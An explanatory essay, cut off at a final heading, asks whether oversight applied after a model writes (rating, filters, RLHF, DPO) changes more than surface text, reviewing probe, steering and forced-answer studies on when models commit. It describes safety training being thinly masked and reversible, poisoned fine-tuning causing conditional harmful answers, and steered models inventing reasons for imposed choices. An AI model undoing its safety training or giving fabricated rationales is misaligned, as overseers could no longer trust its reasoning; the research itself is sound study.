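# Can oversight that comes too late correct more than the surface?

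## The claim and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Companies that offer these models use several kinds of oversight to keep the text accurate and decent, and most kinds apply only after the model has written something. For example, people rate finished answers, and developers train the model on the ratings. A model can also criticise its own draft and write a second one. Or a separate program can read the answer and block it or soften its wording before anyone receives it.

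One objection to this kind of oversight is that it comes too late. By the time anyone reads the text, the model has settled what to say or do, and the correction changes the wording but not whatever produced it. If that is right, an answer with no visible faults is poor evidence about a model, because the same tendency could return in a setting that nobody checks.

### How a language model writes

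The program first splits a request into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the next steps. The model has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position. The state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The model uses the final layer's state at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

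A model's internal states, called activations, differ from token to token, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed as it writes. Editing a half-finished text can change the rest of the answer, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. Editing a finished text changes nothing in the model unless someone feeds the text back in or trains the model on it.

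Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training post-training.

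### The argument

An invented example illustrates the objection. An employer pastes two CVs into a chat and asks a model which applicant to invite for an interview. Ruth is 58, Tom is 31, and they have the same qualifications. The model's draft recommends Tom and adds that Ruth may struggle to keep up. A correction removes that remark, and the employer reads that both candidates are strong and that Tom is the closer fit, but Ruth still doesn't get an interview.

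In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The model settles its decision at some moment.
2. A correction after that moment acts only on the text.
3. Changing the text leaves the source of the decision in place.

Therefore, late correction is only surface correction.

Evidence could count against each premise. There would be no moment of decision if the model kept changing its preferred applicant until it wrote the name, or if a mild nudge could reverse the preference at any point. In some experiments, models settle on an action before they write out any reasoning, which supports the premise that there is such a moment, at least in those settings.

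The claim that a correction acts only on the text is false if the correction also changes the model's activations or weights. This is easy to show for a text still in progress, where changing the text can change the model's next decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze, where it had to fetch a key and open a door. They then took part of the reasoning the model had written at one step and pasted it in at another step, where it had chosen a different move. The model gave the move that matched the pasted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original choice only 0.13 to 0.17.

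The premise that the source of the decision survives correction is false if someone corrects a model through text alone and the old preference no longer appears under any reasonable test. Disproving this premise would remove support for the conclusion but wouldn't show that the conclusion is false. However, because the conclusion includes the word "only", a single late correction that clearly removed a commitment would refute it.

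The idea that the source survives resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining (the long first stage that produces the base model) and that later training mostly teaches it a style and format. Lambert rejects this because a base model trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning can learn to write out long reasoning and score higher on a whole range of reasoning tests. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis lacked a precise definition. The paper supplies one based on the length of the program one must add to a pretrained model to get good performance on a task. Before post-training, that length is often megabytes or gigabytes, and afterwards it is less than a kilobyte. This fits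 the view that the abilities were there all along, but it doesn't show whether preferences survive too, since a model can keep everything it knows and still stop preferring Tom.

On safety, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closer to the objection in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They describe the usual post-training methods as reshaping surface behaviour, and raise the possibility that safety measures introduced too late are superficial and easy to remove. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) are more cautious in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They discuss the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing what lies underneath, but treat it as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models and methods.

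Part of the trouble is that "the source of the decision" can mean either what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could read the right answer from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers made poor use of that information, and post-training made them worse on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. What the models represented about the texts stayed largely the same, but how they turned it into an answer changed. The change was not only at the end of the process, because in the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from every stage, the weights responsible for the authorship judgment were in the early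 layers. By analogy, a corrected model might still represent Ruth's age but no longer count it against her, and it would be odd to call that a surface correction.

### Three meanings of "late"

A correction can be late within one response. Suppose the model writes ten lines of reasoning about Ruth and Tom and has settled on Tom by the second. A filter that halts the answer at line five is late, and so is the question "Am I being fair?" if the model writes it at line five. The filter ends the answer, but the question becomes part of the model's input for the remaining lines and may still change the recommendation.

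A correction can also come late, after the draft is finished but before its reader sees it. For example, the recommendation of Tom is complete, but the employer has not seen it. Three kinds of oversight work at this stage.

In critique and revision, the model receives its own draft together with a written principle, such as a rule against judging applicants by age. It writes a criticism of the draft and then a new version. It computes the new version afresh with the criticism in view, so it could recommend Ruth, but it could also keep Tom and drop the remark. Either way, the next employer's request goes to a model with the same weights, unless the developers then train the model on its revised answers.

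An output filter is a separate system that reads a model's answer, either once it is complete or as it appears, and lets it through or blocks it. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper about what should count as making a model forget, excludes filters because they leave the weights unchanged. The premise that a correction acts only on the text is therefore close to true for filters because of how they are built. If the harm lies in the text itself, as with instructions for a poison, blocking the text still prevents that harm, whatever remains inside the model.

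In rewriting, a model changes the tone or wording of a finished text but keeps its message. The text may come from another model or from a person. In the hiring example, a rewriter would make the remark about Ruth polite. Its instructions give it no reason to reconsider the choice of Tom, so a rewriter that works as intended leaves that decision in the text.

The last sense of "late" concerns the model's training. Suppose the base model learned a bias against older workers from web pages in its training data. Developers try to correct this only months later, usually with one of two methods.

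Lambert describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first train the base model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect people's comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model to score answers. Finally, the model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and a model can learn to score well in ways nobody intended. A rater who sees the answer about Ruth and Tom will mark down the insulting remark. The same rater may give full marks to a courteous answer that picks Tom, because one answer does not reveal a pattern.

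Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same request and adjust the model's weights directly to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

Although RLHF and DPO act too late to change the answer being judged, they can affect every later answer. The rating cannot help Ruth, but the weights change before the next applicant's CV arrives. This is a weak point in the argument, because "after the decision" describes a filter well but applies to RLHF only for answers already used in training. Experiments are needed to determine whether RLHF and DPO remove a preference or teach the model to word it better.

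### Commitment and surface correction

A commitment is an internal state that favours one answer or action and resists later attempts to change it. Predictability alone doesn't establish a commitment, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. If a model always picks the most probable token, restarting it from halfway through an answer reproduces the same ending every time. The ending was predictable from the start, so its predictability doesn't show when the model came to prefer it.

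Their own measure looks at probabilities instead. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it put the verdict on the last line. At each token before the verdict they computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer at that point. Commitment starts at the first token where the favoured answer is the one the model will eventually give, δ is at least 2 in size (about 88% against 12%), and the favourite never flips again before the verdict. On average that point came 17 to 31 tokens ahead of the verdict in the main tests. The measure follows the model's eventual answer whether or not it is correct.

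The requirement that the favoured answer never flips matters because a model can favour an answer early and then abandon it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often give the right answer when asked for it immediately, but then lost it partway through their reasoning and settled on a stable answer near the end.

Even a stable preference may change under pressure. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's maze reasoning and added one sentence saying that its second choice was the correct move. When the move the model would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, the preference switched to the suggested move every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in under 10%. Many of these preferences would have lasted without the interference,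 but they were hardly commitments in the strict sense.

A surface correction changes the visible text but leaves the commitment behind it in place, so the commitment shows again under another test. If a model gives an employer a courteous answer today but tomorrow proposes a lower salary for Ruth than for Tom, the correction was a surface one.

Here, "decision" and "belief" are operational terms for measurements such as δ, and they don't imply an inner life. Okcu and colleagues give the same caveat about their own terms, and Zhang and colleagues add that their score depends on which words count as "yes" and "no".

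### Five tests

One test is to read the model's internal state with a **probe**, a simple classifier. Researchers record the model's activations on many requests, label each request, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. For the hiring model, they could label each pair of CVs by the applicant the model went on to recommend, then check whether a probe can still detect the preference after a correction has cleaned up the wording. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes the main pitfall, which is that activations can contain information the model doesn't use. A probe might find Ruth's age in a model that no longer acts on it. A probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so careful researchers train a second one on random labels and compare the two.

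In **steering**, researchers add a direction to a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. A common method is to average the activations for each of two behaviours, such as recommending the older and the younger applicant, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a vector *v*, and the model then runs with *h* + α*v* in place of its activations *h*, where α sets the strength. If the recommendation changes as expected, the direction has some influence on it. A failure is harder to interpret. Okcu and colleagues could tell from the activations how decided their model was, yet a steering vector produced the intended change in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. They do not conclude that the model ignores the information, since another layer or a different edit might have worked. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language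 Models* (2026) notes that success varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer.

**Asking in another form** tests whether a correction that holds for one question also holds for related ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They asked the models about the fact directly, had them write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and argued against the fact over several turns. Models that had the fact only from a prompt used it in such tasks but often dropped it when challenged, while many models trained on invented documents about the fact kept it. In the hiring case, one would ask for salary offers or a shortlist of twenty. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats an ability as concealed, rather than erased by training,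 if a prompt alone brings it back.

The danger is that the form of the question produces the difference. One of Slocum's models had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the error in a text. It isn't obvious which response reflects what the model really believes.

One test adds cues from earlier training to the prompt, because bad behaviour may survive only in settings that resemble the data that taught it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, then gave it matched pairs of prompts. "How do I make a quick buck?" drew no harmful answers, but the same question about the maritime industry drew them 4.3% of the time. A remark about being bored on a fishing trip drew harmful answers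 8.7% of the time, while one about a road trip drew none. Some wordings can draw bad answers from any model, so researchers also have to put the same questions to a model that never saw the bad data. A test that finds no bad behaviour is also inconclusive, because the researcher may have picked the wrong cue.

One test is to **train the model further**. If earlier training only suppressed a behaviour, a little more training should bring it back quickly. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), researchers trained models until they almost stopped producing stories with a plot twist, then trained them on such stories again. These models relearned the skill from fewer examples than a control model needed, and ended up better at it. However, the extra training might teach the behaviour afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from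 Language Model Weights?* (2024) addresses this by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others that are independent of them, so the retraining cannot have supplied the right answers. Yoon and colleagues set the strictest standard, a comparison with a model trained from scratch without the data in question. Hardly anyone can afford that for the largest models, and most studies use a weaker control.

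## Models that choose an action before they reason about it

The argument against late correction assumes that a model settles its decision at some moment, and the argument's strength depends on when that moment comes. An objection halfway through the reasoning is already late if the model made its choice before writing any of it, but the objection can still influence a choice that takes shape as the model writes.

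Reasoning models make this easier to study because they write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers can read the model's activations before the trace begins, cut the trace short and have the model answer immediately, or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

Much of this work concerns tool calls. A tool is an outside program, such as a weather service, that a model operates by writing a command in a fixed format. For each request, the model either calls a tool or replies in words, so its choice is easy to record.

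### Reading the choice in advance

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In the first set, When2Call, the correct response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing details or say that no available tool fits. They built the second set from the BFCL benchmark, mixing simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that none of the tools fit.

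They let each model reason and act as usual, and labelled each case by whether the model called a tool. They recorded the activations at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. They trained a separate probe to predict the label at each position and sampled layer, and tested it on cases not used in training.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to one in which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. Before the model had written any reasoning tokens, the best probes had AUROCs above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three of them.

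The choice then became harder to read, with the scores dipping about 5% of the way into the trace before climbing back to nearly 1 by its end. In the paper's examples, the traces open by restating the request. The activations at those tokens may hold less information about the outcome, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the model wavered.

The early reading agreed with the late reading, taken at the end of the trace, more than 80% of the time, and the late reading matched the model's action almost perfectly. When the two readings differed, either the model changed its choice while reasoning or the early reading was wrong, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

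### Steering the choice

To check whether the models used what the probes had read, Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried steering. They took their direction from the difference in pre-reasoning activations between cases with and without a tool call, then added it to encourage a call or subtracted it to discourage one, at several strengths. They did this on 100 new cases for each model, request set and direction. At the strongest setting, these shares of the choices flipped:

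| Model and requests | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they added a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It flipped nothing, so the flips don't come from disturbing the model in some general way.

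In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. When steered toward the call, it still notes that the tool doesn't fit the request, but reasons that the user must want it anyway and sets the volume to 100. In another example, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool is available. When steered away from the call, the model questions whether it also needs the name of the state, writes almost three times as much reasoning, and asks for more information.

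Two other language models classified the steered answers by how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on the category of 58 induced tool calls. In 53, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call, and in the other five it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering suppressed a call, the model rarely invented anything and usually hedged at greater length. A person who read only the reasoning would often have found a plausible reason for a choice that the researchers had imposed, which is a problem for anyone who plans to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

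These flips show that the direction influences the choice, but they don't show that the state before the reasoning fixes it, because the researchers steered the model at every token it read or wrote. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched off, the strongest steering induced a call in only 29% of the When2Call cases, against 62% with reasoning. If the early state alone determined the choice, the reasoning should have made little difference. It seems more likely that steering changes the text a little at each step and that the changed text then pushes the model further toward the steered choice.

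The case for an early decision is simpler for tool calls made without any reasoning, where the model has no trace in which to reconsider. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reduces this decision to whether the marker that opens a tool call is the model's most probable first token. Transplanting one layer's state restored the call on every prompt where a change in wording had removed it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) extends this to the choice among several tools. Across eight models, steering switched the call to a chosen tool in 56–78% of the tool pairs tested.

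### When the answer stops changing

A second method needs no access to the activations. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model write its full reasoning trace. They then cut the trace after each sentence, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model answer at once. They call this forced answer completion. It produces a series of answers, A₀ to Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all n sentences.

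The final switch index, t*, is the last position at which the next answer differs:

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }.

If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention.

Suppose a model writes six sentences about whether to interview Ruth or Tom, the two applicants in the earlier example, and each sentence is 40 tokens long. The forced answers might run as follows:

| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
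|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Tom | Tom | Ruth | Tom | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |

The answer switches three times: between positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The last switch starts from position 3, so t* = 3. The final answer is in place once the model has written sentence 4. By then it has written 160 of the trace's 240 tokens, so 80 tokens follow the last switch.

Brief reversals like the one at sentence 3 are common, so Datta and colleagues also smooth the series by accepting a new answer only after it has held for several sentences in a row. With a threshold of two sentences, the smoothed series stays with Tom through sentence 4 and moves to Ruth at sentence 5. This reduces three switches to one and dates it a sentence late.

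For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries and that the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. Smoothing flatters the first figure a little: the unsmoothed results, weighted by the number of examples in each task, come to about 37%. Either way, the average hides very large differences between tasks. These are the unsmoothed results:

| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Average number of switches |
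|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 |

The headline figure could have been 3% or 80% with a different mix of tasks. The other models tested show the same contrast. GPT-OSS-20B, at its medium reasoning setting, kept one answer throughout in 93% of tool choices but only 8% of the numeric problems, where it changed its answer almost 14 times on average.

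On three harder benchmarks, including problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens still came after the last change of answer. So there may well be a moment of decision in mathematics too, but it comes after a good deal of work.

A model's last switch can be identified only after its reasoning ends. In the hiring example, the model reaches Ruth at sentence 4, but it had also reached Ruth at sentence 2 and then switched away, so nobody reading at sentence 4 could tell that the answer was final. Forced answers show that a preference lasted through the reasoning the model wrote, but they don't show what would have happened if someone had objected.

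### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Some of the clearest evidence against an early decision comes from arithmetic. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 school word problems, stopping it after each step to ask for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three. It reached 56% only with the complete reasoning. Of the problems the model eventually got right, it could already answer 3.5% after the first step. For a 7B model from the same family, the share was 4.1%. The samples are small, and the true shares could be near 10%, but even then the models would need later steps to get most of their correct answers.

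This measure counts only correct answers, so the model could have favoured a wrong answer early on. If it did, it later gave that answer up, which is just as hard to reconcile with an early commitment.

In a second test, Garcia gave the model the beginning of a known correct solution and lengthened it step by step. Accuracy rose from 2% with none of the solution to 27% with two steps, 77% with four and 99% with all of it. The steps contained information the model needed and didn't have at the start. The late-settling answers in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* fit this pattern, since they also came from written-out arithmetic.

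Difficulty also matters in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, probes could read the final answer long before the trace revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard, multi-step science questions, the models appeared to work out the answer in the text. Stopping the models once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but at most 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. Passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden insight appeared almost only in answers where the probes also recorded a large shift, so these passages usually reflected real reasoning.

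In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found an action that forms late, so timing doesn't neatly separate actions from calculations. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation among several people and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They probed its activations before and after the reasoning. They also trained a classifier on only the words of the conversation, because some decisions can be predicted from the situation without looking inside the model.

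Before the reasoning, the probe on the activations scored an AUROC of 0.664 and the classifier that saw only the words scored 0.631, with overlapping margins of error. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent also tested a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to give its decision without reasoning first. In that version, the decision was readable at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the matching text baseline. A model can therefore decide early or late on the same task, depending on its training and whether it reasons first.

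The probe may score highly after the reasoning because the model has by then written out its case for speaking or staying silent, and the probe can recover the decision from that text. Mendi and Bent therefore also tested whether the reasoning affected the action. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from breaking the usual format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the original ones, which showed that the content had a modest but reliable influence.

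The main tool-call probe results of Esakkiraja and colleagues include no similar text baseline (a classifier trained on the wording alone), so part of the probes' early AUROC may reflect how obvious the requests were. For example, if a user wants a song and the only tool is a volume control, almost anyone could predict that a sensible model won't call it.

### Redirecting a choice with one sentence

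Okcu and colleagues measured how hard it is to change a decision once it has started to form, which none of the results above show. They used the text maze described earlier, where gpt-oss-20b chooses one of four moves at each step.

They first tracked the model's preference with forced answers. The probability of its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, and half the decisions had settled by 49% of the way through the trace. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference later switched at least once in 8.9% of cases. Where the trace contained a clear written conclusion, the forced answer had usually settled about 500 tokens earlier.

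For the insertion experiment, they stopped the model at 240 points, chosen to cover the whole range from weak to strong preferences. They worded the opposing sentence like the model's own reasoning, as a double-check that favoured the second-choice move. Besides the neutral sentence, they tried one that supported the current favourite, and they forced a move after each sentence. The main analysis covers the 201 cases in which the second choice differed from the move the model went on to make.

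The opposing sentence always overrode weak preferences and overrode the strongest ones less often. Between those extremes, it succeeded 92.5% of the time when the eventual move had a probability of 0.7 to 0.85, and 90% of the time when the probability was 0.85 to 0.95. The supporting sentence raised the favourite's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

The resistance could come from the strength of the preference or from how much the model had already written. These are hard to separate because the model grows more certain as it reasons. Certainty and position in the trace have a correlation of 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no tendency to rise or fall together. The inserted sentence had less effect when the model was more certain (a correlation of −0.42) and when the sentence came later in the trace (−0.44).

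Okcu and colleagues then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how certainty relates to the effect among interruptions at similar positions. It was −0.175, which is probably not due to chance (p = 0.013) but is small. Judging roughly by the squared correlations, certainty accounts for about 18% of the variation in ranks before the adjustment for position and about 3% after it.

So strong preferences appear protective mostly because they tend to occur late. By then the model has also written more text in favour of its move, and one new sentence may have less effect after 2,000 tokens than after 200. We can't tell from the experiment whether that is the reason. For the argument about lateness, the plain correlation with position is more useful, because someone trying to correct a model needs to know that a later sentence works less often, whatever the mechanism. Even so, a single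 unsupported sentence overturned most of the preferences at 95% or above.

The test favored the correction in two ways. The model had to move immediately after the inserted sentence, so it couldn't recheck the grid and recover. The sentence also appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where an outside reviewer usually can't write, so the result doesn't directly apply to asking a model to revise a finished answer.

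The content of the added text also matters. Naming a particular alternative worked far better than telling the model to disregard earlier reasoning. In a related test, Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different maze position and then told it to disregard that reasoning. The instruction changed the move in only 5.8% of cases and produced the intended move in 1%.

Late text can even outweigh early text. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-7B correct working for word problems together with a wrong answer. The model repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last line of the working, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. This weakness may occur mainly in small models, because Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong last line in only 1% of cases.

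### Predictability and commitment

The probes and forced answers above establish only that a choice is predictable. To count as a commitment, the choice must also resist attempts to change it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) measured both predictability and resistance to change on the same tasks. Five models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. The models write out reasoning when asked but lack the special training of reasoning models.

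The researchers trained probes on the last token before the reasoning. They also took 50 correct answers for each model and task and tried two changes. In one they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, to see whether the model needed it. In the other they used a lightly edited version that pointed to the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
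|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to reach it. Yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half the answers in every model. Social judgments were just as predictable but much harder to overturn. Logical deduction was the least predictable task, but its answers held up better than those on anachronisms. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model holds an answer firmly. Cox and colleagues describe the answers as formed before the reasoning but "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can still overturn them.

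Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than equally strong steering in random directions. Sometimes the model made up a premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases it stated true premises and drew the wrong conclusion from them. One steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible. As with the tool calls, the researchers kept steering until the model had written its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. In the same experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, steering along the probe's direction had barely more effect than steering in a random direction, even on anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9.

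A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines probes placed just before a model mentions a possible answer. On two of the paper's test sets, much of what these probes detect could be the option the model is about to mention, which may not be its final answer. The paper also warns that a probe may fail because it was trained badly, even when the information is there. So the weak early readings in the speak-or-stay-silent experiment don't prove that the model had no leaning.

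The premise that a model decides early fits best where the model can choose without working anything out, as when it picks a tool, recalls a fact or judges whether an action is acceptable. It fits badly where later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as in arithmetic. It fits the maze only partly, because the model's choice usually settles around the middle of the trace. Choosing between Ruth and Tom is probably like picking a tool, because a model can prefer one CV to another without working anything out. But none of these experiments involved hiring, and an early preference for Tom might be as easy to overturn as an answer about anachronisms.

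## Preference training that reduces toxic and unsafe answers

The experiments on timing changed a model's text or activations while it was answering, but not its weights. RLHF and DPO change the weights, so they might remove a tendency permanently instead of interrupting it once. Much of the research on what this training changes inside a model concerns toxic language and harmful requests.

### Steering around toxic text

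An early detailed account came from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a base model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, so the interest of the study is now partly historical. The model has 24 layers, and each layer contains a block of 4,096 small units called neurons. Neuron *i* has two vectors, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The block takes the current internal state *x* and adds to it

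Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

The product x · kᵢ is large when the state and the key point the same way. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. The key therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value determines which words the active neuron makes more probable.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless comments, using 561,808 labelled examples. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. The probe is a direction in the model's activations, so they looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly the same way. These vectors mostly promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms. As a check, they subtracted one of these vectors from the final layer's state while the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out very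 toxic text, the average score from an automated toxicity rater fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

They then built 24,576 training pairs for DPO. Each pair had a sentence from Wikipedia with two continuations, one that GPT-2 wrote normally and one that they had pushed towards toxicity with the help of the probe. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

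Here y⁺ is the harmless continuation and y⁻ is the toxic one. π is a continuation's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The constant β sets how much the differences count, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the harmless text becomes more likely, and the toxic text less likely, relative to the original model. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and slightly reduced fluency.

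Yet the weights had hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new versions of every set of weights was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still in the model, but their neurons were much less active. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers had added up to an offset, a consistent shift in the internal state that kept it away from the toxic keys.

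As a made-up example, suppose the state is (3, 1) and a toxic neuron's key is (1, −1). Their dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers add an offset of (−2, 1), the state becomes (1, 2) and the dot product becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The neuron is then almost inactive, although its key and value have not changed.

Lee and colleagues also raised the model's toxicity score back to 0.458, slightly above its original score, without training it on any toxic text. In this model, at least, DPO had left the means of producing toxic text in place. They suggest that the changes were so small and widely spread because the DPO loss compares the model with the original and discourages large departures from it.

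### What the toxic neurons leave unexplained

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, then tested how much of the effect came from lower activations in toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does with DPO.

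| Model | Original toxicity | Toxic neurons changed | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

(The scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones because Yang and colleagues used another toxicity rater.)

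Most of the drop in toxicity came from elsewhere, as the net result of slight shifts that DPO made to activations across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons now pushed the state less towards toxicity than before, while the rest pushed it more.

The helpful neurons fall into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Training lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. When Yang and colleagues copied the new activations of all four groups into the original models, toxicity fell below the level DPO reached in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models.

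They could also imitate DPO without training. Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity, matched or beat DPO in all four models. However, the models scored somewhat lower on a test of how well they continue Wikipedia sentences.

Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". Their data support "thinly", in the sense that each neuron changed very little. "Masked" is harder to establish because it implies that the old behaviour could still be uncovered. Copying activations shows how DPO lowers toxicity, but not whether the toxicity would come back. The direct evidence on whether it would is still the test on GPT-2, the smallest and oldest of the four models.

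### Refusals that depend on their opening words

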